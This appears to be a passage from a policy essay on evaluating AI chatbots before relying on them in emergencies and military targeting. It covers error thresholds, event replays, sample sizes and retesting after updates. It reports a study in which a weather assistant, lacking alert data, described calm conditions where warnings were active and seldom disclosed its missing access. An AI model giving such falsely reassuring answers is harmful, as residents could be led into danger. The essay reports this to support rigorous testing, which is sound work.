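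This argument works well for routine tasks. If a chatbot fills in a travel form incorrectly, somebody in the finance office will probably send it back, and the agency can learn from the error with little harm done. The argument works less well where errors are serious and hard to notice, because an agency can't improve a tool by using it if nobody records its errors. A resident who drives into a fire because of a wrong answer may never report the error, and an analyst may not find out for months that a chatbot misidentified a brigade.

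Critics of light testing also deny that it speeds up adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows whether a system works and helps users learn where it doesn't. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in FedScoop that without such safeguards agencies risk failed projects, wasted public money and harm to the public.

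Accuracy testing needn't take long, either. The test by Suzgun and colleagues covered two weeks of news, and one that large would have fit easily into the months ChatGPT spent in security testing.

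## What evaluation would justify use in emergencies and military work?

US rules set no maximum error rate, so an agency that wants to rely on a chatbot in an emergency has to choose a limit and show that the chatbot stays within it. Suppose the sheriff's county wants a tool that answers only the question "Is this warning in force for this place?", at first for its duty officers and later for residents. This narrow task makes a good example because people ask the question in every disaster and it has a definite answer at any moment.

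### What each mistake costs

The tool can answer yes, no or "I can't tell, check the sheriff's page". Answering no while a warning is in force is a false all-clear, and answering yes when there is none is a false alarm. The county has to decide how much worse the false all-clear is. Say it puts a false all-clear at 1,000 points, a false alarm at 10 and "I can't tell" at 1. If *q* is the chance that a warning is in force, the expected costs are:

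| Answer | Expected cost | Cheapest when |
|---|---|---|
| "No warning is in force" | 1,000 × *q* | *q* is below 0.1% |
| "A warning is in force" | 10 × (1 − *q*) | *q* is above 90% |
| "I can't tell" | 1 | *q* is anywhere in between |

The tool therefore needs to be 99.9% sure to give an all-clear, but only 90% sure to report a warning. This scoring adapts the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed by setting a different penalty for each kind of mistake. If the sheriff's website goes down, not answering does more harm. Raising the penalty for not answering from 1 point to 5 lowers the two thresholds to 99.5% and 50%.

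These points are invented. Emergency managers should set the real ones before the test, because anyone who sets them afterwards can choose values the tool has already met.

The tester also has to count false alarms and false all-clears separately. In a county that is under a warning 1% of the time, a tool that always said "no warning" would be right 99% of the time but would miss every warning. The false all-clear rate should therefore include only questions asked while a warning is in force. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey, similarly notes that most failures of systems that act for their users are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and that average accuracy hides the difference.

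If residents ask 50,000 questions a year while warnings are in force, a false all-clear rate of 1 in 100 means 500 dangerous answers, and 1 in 1,000 means 50. Suppose the county settles on 1 in 1,000.

### Replaying past events

The least expensive way to start is to replay past events. The tester picks a moment, gives the tool only the information available then, asks a question and checks the answer against a time-stamped key. For the wildfire, the tester would ask about an east-side address as of 2:09, 2:11, 5:29, 5:31, 7:04 and 7:06. Many of the questions should be set just after a change, when mistakes are most likely. If they were spread evenly over the day, most would cover hours when nothing happened.

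The answer key needs to record both when the sheriff signed an order and when it appeared in his alert feed. He might sign it at 7:05 and the feed might carry it at 7:07. If a resident asks at 7:06 whether there is an order and the tool says no, the answer is wrong even though the tool read the feed correctly. By scoring each answer against both times, the county can tell which errors a better model would fix and which need a faster feed.

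A tester can't easily reconstruct the web as it stood at an earlier moment. For *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved results from four web search services every two days for 150 questions about future events. Once the outcomes were known, they reran the searches with date filters meant to exclude pages published after the original search. The new results still made the outcome almost explicit for up to 92% of the questions. One reason is that a page can keep its old date after someone rewrites it, as when a match preview becomes a report of the result.

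The county should therefore save its alerts, web pages and search results as events happen. If it also keeps every edit to its own records, it can more easily rebuild them as they stood at an earlier moment. *What Could the Agent See at 19:05?* (2026) describes software that rebuilds simulated business records in this way. It starts from the final version, undoes every change made after the chosen moment and hides whatever a given user was not allowed to see, so two tests on the same records use exactly the same material.

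The training data must also not include how the event ended, so the replay should use events from after the model's training cutoff. A model with a cutoff of June 2026, for example, was probably trained on reports about the Kamchatka tsunami.

### A first attempt with real weather alerts

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) has already replayed real warnings on a small scale, to test a weather assistant that Fadurudeen had built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. He began after a version without access to alert data wrongly reported no alerts for Tucson, Arizona, where the National Weather Service had issued two. Because the service's public feed mainly carries current alerts, he recorded them for four days in October 2026. He then fixed a set of 117 test cases, of which 69 had an active alert, 32 had none and 16 were outside the United States.

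| Version of the assistant | False reassurance, alert cases | Any alarm, quiet cases | At least a moderate alarm, quiet cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees alerts, full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0% | 0% |
| Sees alerts, plain instructions | 0 of 69 | 88% | 3% |
| No alerts, plain instructions | 26 of 69 | 97% | 47% |
| No alerts, told to disclose this | 31 of 69 | 100% | 47% |

Giving the model access to the alerts eliminated the false reassurance. It continued when the model was only instructed to state that it had no access to them. Just 12 of 69 answers included that statement, and 31 described calm conditions or no immediate threat. None of the false answers in the test explicitly denied that an alert existed, so a resident would have had to infer that there was no danger.

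A test should also measure false alarms. With plain instructions, the assistant that could see the alert feed still raised some alarm in 28 of 32 places that had no alert, though nearly always a minor one. Adding one sentence to the instructions about what to say when there are no alerts cut this to 10 of 32.

Fadurudeen also found several ways a test can mislead. The ten tsunami warnings in his first set of cases all turned out to be test broadcasts. A program that searched the answers for telltale phrases caught only 4 of the 57 falsely reassuring ones. In a pilot with 16 cases, the instruction to disclose had seemed to solve the problem completely. A county should therefore deliberately include test messages in its replay and have people read the answers, or at least check any automatic grader against human readers' judgments.

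His zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. The 69 alert cases came from only 59 separate events, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. He was the only grader, and he rewrote the grading categories after a first pass had found false reassurance in 9% of the full version's answers. His computer was asleep for 77% of the four days, so he probably missed many short-lived warnings, and the cases include almost no tornado, hurricane or wildfire alerts. Each case was a single snapshot, so the test does not show whether the assistant would notice a reversal like the sheriff's at 7:05.

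Cost is not a serious obstacle. The main study's 585 calls to the model cost $4.73, so 60,000 answers would cost about $500 at the same rate. Most of the expense would come from building the answer key and reading the answers.

The answer key also needs an independent check. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in one popular benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Removing the faulty tasks made the models' confidence match their results better, because a model that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

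### Repeating, rewording and breaking things

If the tool gives a false all-clear to one question 10% of the time, a tester who asks it five times has a 59% chance of missing the error. Asking 20 times cuts that chance to 12%, and asking 50 times cuts it to 0.5%. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which studied harmful answers, found that estimates of the failure rate stabilize after about 20 to 50 repeats. The county could repeat each question 20 times if it concerns the minutes after a change, and five times otherwise.

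The tester should also reword each question, because residents will ask "can I go home", misspell the street or write in Spanish. Rabanser and colleagues gave each model five rewordings of every task and also made its tools fail at random, with 20% probability. Most models handled the failures well, but some did noticeably worse when the wording changed.

Most of those failures produced a visible sign, such as an error message. A connection can also fail silently, as in the versions of Fadurudeen's assistant that never received the alerts and had no sign that anything was missing. The county should test at least three kinds of broken feed: one that returns an error, one that returns an empty list, and one that stopped updating at 6:50 but still looks normal. An empty list may mean that there are no warnings or that the software failed to fetch them, and the tool must not treat a failed fetch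 as an all-clear.

Testers need separate questions for false premises and conflicting sources. A tester might ask why the sheriff lifted the order for the west side, when he lifted it only for the east. Another question could pair the 7:05 order with a television station's page that still describes the east side as open. The tool should rely on the order. When two authorities contradict each other, the tool should report both positions and refer the resident to the authority that controls the road.

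### How many questions are enough?

If the tool's true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, so a tester who sees no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the county needs to ask about 3,000 questions about moments when a warning was in force and get no false all-clears.

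Drug safety specialists apply the same "rule of three" to side effects that no patient had in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that finding no events doesn't prove there is no risk, and advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked. In Fadurudeen's test, for example, his phrase-matching program would have missed most of the false reassurance.

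A tool that makes an error can still pass, but the county would need about 4,740 questions to show the same limit with one false all-clear, and about 6,300 with two. A larger test that allows a few errors is often fairer, because a tool with a true error rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the limit, would still fail the 3,000-question test 63% of the time.

The county must fix the number in advance rather than rerun the test until the tool passes. A tool that errs exactly 1 time in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one test in ten.

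All this assumes that the questions are independent, and questions about the same fire are not. A tool that misreads the sheriff's map may get every question about that fire wrong. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of questions per event and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same event. With 100 events, 20 questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The 2,000 questions are equivalent to about 299 independent ones, so a perfect score shows an error rate below about 1%, rather than the 0.15% it would show if all 2,000 were independent.

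| Events | Questions per event | Total questions | Independent equivalent | Upper limit if no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 3% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 299 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 329 | 0.9% |
| 1,005 | 20 | 20,100 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The county needs about 1,000 events to show that a model meets its limit of 1 in 1,000, and asking ten times as many questions about the same 100 events hardly helps. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that repeating questions is also no substitute for asking new ones. A tester who asks 150 questions 20 times each should average the repeats for each question and count 150 questions, not 3,000.

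The assumed correlation of 0.3 is not extreme. Miller found that the correct margin of error on a reading test with many questions per passage was about three times the naive one, a design effect of about nine. If the tool makes no errors, the county can't estimate the correlation from the test and has to take it from earlier results or assume the worst case, a correlation of 1. A perfect score on 100 events would then show only that the error rate is below 3%.

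Standard formulas can also make results look more precise than they are. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual confidence intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for methods that adjust for grouping. Software such as *evalci* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of questions. This doesn't help when the model made no errors, because every resample will have no errors either.

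### Silent running in live events

A tool that passes the replay should next run silently during real events. It receives the real feeds and questions, but nobody acts on its answers, and staff answer as usual. Afterwards the tester compares both sets of answers with the answer key. This exposes problems that a replay can miss, such as overloaded servers and questions nobody thought to include. Someone outside the duty room should still watch the tool's answers as they come in, because it would be wrong to withhold a warning that the staff had missed.

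Live events accumulate slowly. If a county has 20 a year and the tool makes no mistakes in any of them, the county has shown only that the tool fails in fewer than 15% of events. Fifty such counties sharing results would have 1,000 events in a year, and if the tool made no mistakes in any of those, the upper limit on its failure rate would fall to 0.3%. The true limit would be somewhat higher, because one hurricane can hit a dozen counties and their results would not be independent.

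### Testing staff with and without the tool

Duty officers may accept the tool's mistakes or reject its correct answers, so the county has to test the officers and the tool together. It could randomly assign officers to work through replayed events with or without the tool, under realistic time limits, and compare their final answers and how long they took.

A good tool makes so few errors that an officer might never see one during the trial, so testers have to plant some to find out whether officers catch them. But if every third answer is wrong, officers will quickly learn to check everything, which they wouldn't do after six months of real use with few errors. Planting a few errors per officer over several weeks would be more realistic. Testers should also switch the tool off without notice and measure how well officers manage without it.

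Such a trial has to be fairly large. Suppose officers give wrong answers 4% of the time without the tool and 2% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the trial needs about 1,140 independent answers in each group. If each officer answers 40 questions and answers by the same officer have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 140 officers. Having every officer work both with and without the tool, on different events, would reduce the number of officers needed, because each officer serves as their own comparison.

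### Retesting after every update

A passing result applies only to the model version, instructions, search tools and data feeds that were tested. If any of these change, the county should rerun the replay and compare the old and new answers question by question. Miller recommends this because comparing only overall scores can miss differences. Suppose the old version gets 20 of 2,000 questions wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong. The new version may have fixed 17 errors and introduced 12, and the net improvement of five could easily be due to chance. The county should read all 12 new errors, because a new false all-clear matters more than several fixed false alarms.

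Vendors sometimes change a model without telling anyone. A daily check of 200 questions, each about a different event, would almost certainly detect a rise in the false all-clear rate to 5%, and would have an 87% chance of detecting a rise to 1%. A tool still at its limit of 1 in 1,000 would give at least one false all-clear on about 18% of days, so a failure should prompt a larger test. Until that test is finished, the county could stop the tool from giving all-clears and let it report only active warnings.

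Replay questions also become less useful over time, because they may end up in a later model's training text. The county should keep adding new events and hold some back from the vendor.

### What existing tests and guidance cover

No published test or guidance covers the whole plan. Live news benchmarks test whether chatbots can find new facts, but they tend to avoid facts that are still changing. For *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) told the model that wrote their questions to leave out any whose answers might change. They say they are working on an extension for such questions, which would be useful here.

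Zhang and colleagues also show why the county must test the exact product it will use. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of their questions correctly with the researchers' own search software but only 40% with Anthropic's official search service. GPT-5.2 answered 74% correctly with the researchers' software and 90% with OpenAI's service. Tao and colleagues likewise found that changing the search service could affect forecast accuracy more than changing the model.

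Disaster benchmarks have a different gap. In *DisastQA* (2026), most models scored close to 100% when the researchers gave them ideal evidence, but a tool used during a real fire has to find that evidence first.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists fabrication, which NIST calls confabulation, as one of those risks. The framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, so the county would still have to choose its own limit. Military operational testing is closer to the staff trial, because US law defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether equipment suits typical military users, but commercial chatbots may bypass it.

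| Work | Covers | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fadurudeen | Real alerts, false reassurance, false alarms | Changing warnings, rewording, staff |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Commercial chatbots, several languages, false premises | Changing answers, a human baseline |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Repeats, rewording, faulty tools, confidence | Breaking events, staff |
| Zhang and colleagues | Recent news, comparison of search tools | Changing answers |
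| Tao and colleagues | Search results saved at the time | Official warnings, changes within a day |
| NIST framework | Managing risk across an organisation | A maximum error rate |
| Military operational testing | Typical users in realistic conditions | Products that never enter it |

### A different bar for each use

The county's limit of 1 in 1,000 suits a tool that answers residents directly. Rabanser and colleagues argue that systems should be more reliable the more independently they act, because an assistant that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when nobody does. The required reliability also depends on how bad the error is and whether the reviewer could notice it.

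| Use | Most serious error | What the reviewer has to check against | Suggested bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an alert from an official's notes | Changing or adding a fact | The official's own notes | Fewer than 1 draft in 100 |
| Summarising field reports | A false statement or a missing one | The original reports, if there is time | At least 99.7% of statements right |
| Answering the public about warnings | A false all-clear | Nothing, if the answer goes straight out | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
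| Supporting targeting | Identifying a protected or wrong site as a target | Independent intelligence, if it exists | Far below 1 in 1,000, plus independent confirmation |

These figures are judgements, and a county or a commander could reasonably choose others. To test drafting, evaluators should check each place, time and instruction in the draft against the official's notes. *CrisiText* (2025), a collection of warning messages for training models, scores drafts partly by how many words they share with a reference answer, and a draft that said "east" instead of "west" would lose very little on that measure.

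Summaries are harder to get right than they seem because each statement adds another chance of error. If a summary makes 20 independent statements and each has a 95% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only 36% of the time. For 95% of such summaries to be free of errors, each statement must be right about 99.7% of the time. Testers must also check for omissions, since a summary could contain 20 true statements and still leave out the only report of a blocked bridge.

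Targeting needs the strictest test, but it is also the hardest use to evaluate. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a list of 2,000 targets would contain about two mistakes on average, and each could kill many people. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent cases without an error. The evidence for checking the model's answers is also much weaker than a sheriff's log, because investigators may never learn what was inside many of the targeted buildings.

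A military tester could still test the tool on past targeting cases that investigators later settled, giving it only the records that existed when officers chose the target. The most revealing cases would be sites whose use had changed, such as a barracks that became a school. Like the reimposed evacuation order, they test whether the tool relies on a record that was once correct but is out of date. A good result could support using the tool to gather and summarise records for analysts. It would not justify treating the tool's answer as confirmation of a target, which has to come from a separate source.

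### Is human performance the right comparison?

A tool doesn't have to be perfect to save lives, because officials make mistakes too. If duty officers working alone give false all-clears 2% of the time, a limit of 1 in 1,000 might rule out a tool that would halve that rate. Showing that a tool's rate is below 2% takes only about 150 independent questions without an error, so a county could do it in weeks.

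This strong objection is a good reason to measure the human error rate before setting the limit. The tester can put the same replayed questions to officers working with their usual tools and under their usual time pressure. Without this baseline, the county can't know whether the tool would make things better or worse.

A model shared by many counties should meet a stricter error limit than the average officer. If 50 counties have officers who each err 2% of the time for unrelated reasons, it is extremely unlikely that even ten will be wrong at the same moment. But if all 50 counties use the same model, one bad update could make them all wrong at once.

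An officer working alone may also be the wrong baseline. A chatbot should have to outperform a plain lookup in the official alert feed, or at least interpret residents' questions better without adding errors.

### What if serious events are too rare?

A county with five evacuations a year would need 200 years to collect 1,000 of them. It can't make up the difference by asking more questions, as the table of events shows. Kaur (2026) argues more generally in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that any practical number of independent trials, even if all are error-free, gives almost no evidence about error rates below a certain level. She calculates that 299 error-free trials are enough to support a limit of 1%, but that very rare harms need other kinds of evidence.

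The shortage of events is less severe than it seems for ordinary warnings. Fadurudeen collected 59 separate events in about four days, even though his computer was asleep most of the time. At that pace, a national project could collect 1,000 in about ten weeks. Wildfires and tornadoes would take longer, and the project might never collect enough major tsunamis.

For the rarest events, a tester can learn more by trying to make the tool fail. Kaur gives an invented example of a test that makes 90% of unsafe systems fail but only 10% of safe ones. Passing it once cuts the odds that a system is unsafe by a factor of nine. In her example, an ordinary benchmark for a 1-in-1,000 harm would need about 4,400 questions to provide as much evidence. A tsunami replay with a broken feed, a false report of cancellation and a leading question is an attempt at that kind of test. But its actual failure rates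 have to be measured on systems already known to be safe or unsafe, and nobody has yet tried such a test on enough of them.

Engineers in other fields also rely on a system's design when testing alone can't show that it is safe enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody could fly the three billion hours without a catastrophic failure needed to prove that, and aviation rules also require flight-critical software to run in a fully predictable way. The county can do the same by leaving the decision to the alert lookup and using the language model only to interpret questions and phrase replies. Programmers can then test the decision on every type of message and on thousands of invented maps, without waiting for a fire. The model might still mistake the town or drop a qualifier, but those errors can occur with any warning,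 so the county can measure them on the frequent ones.
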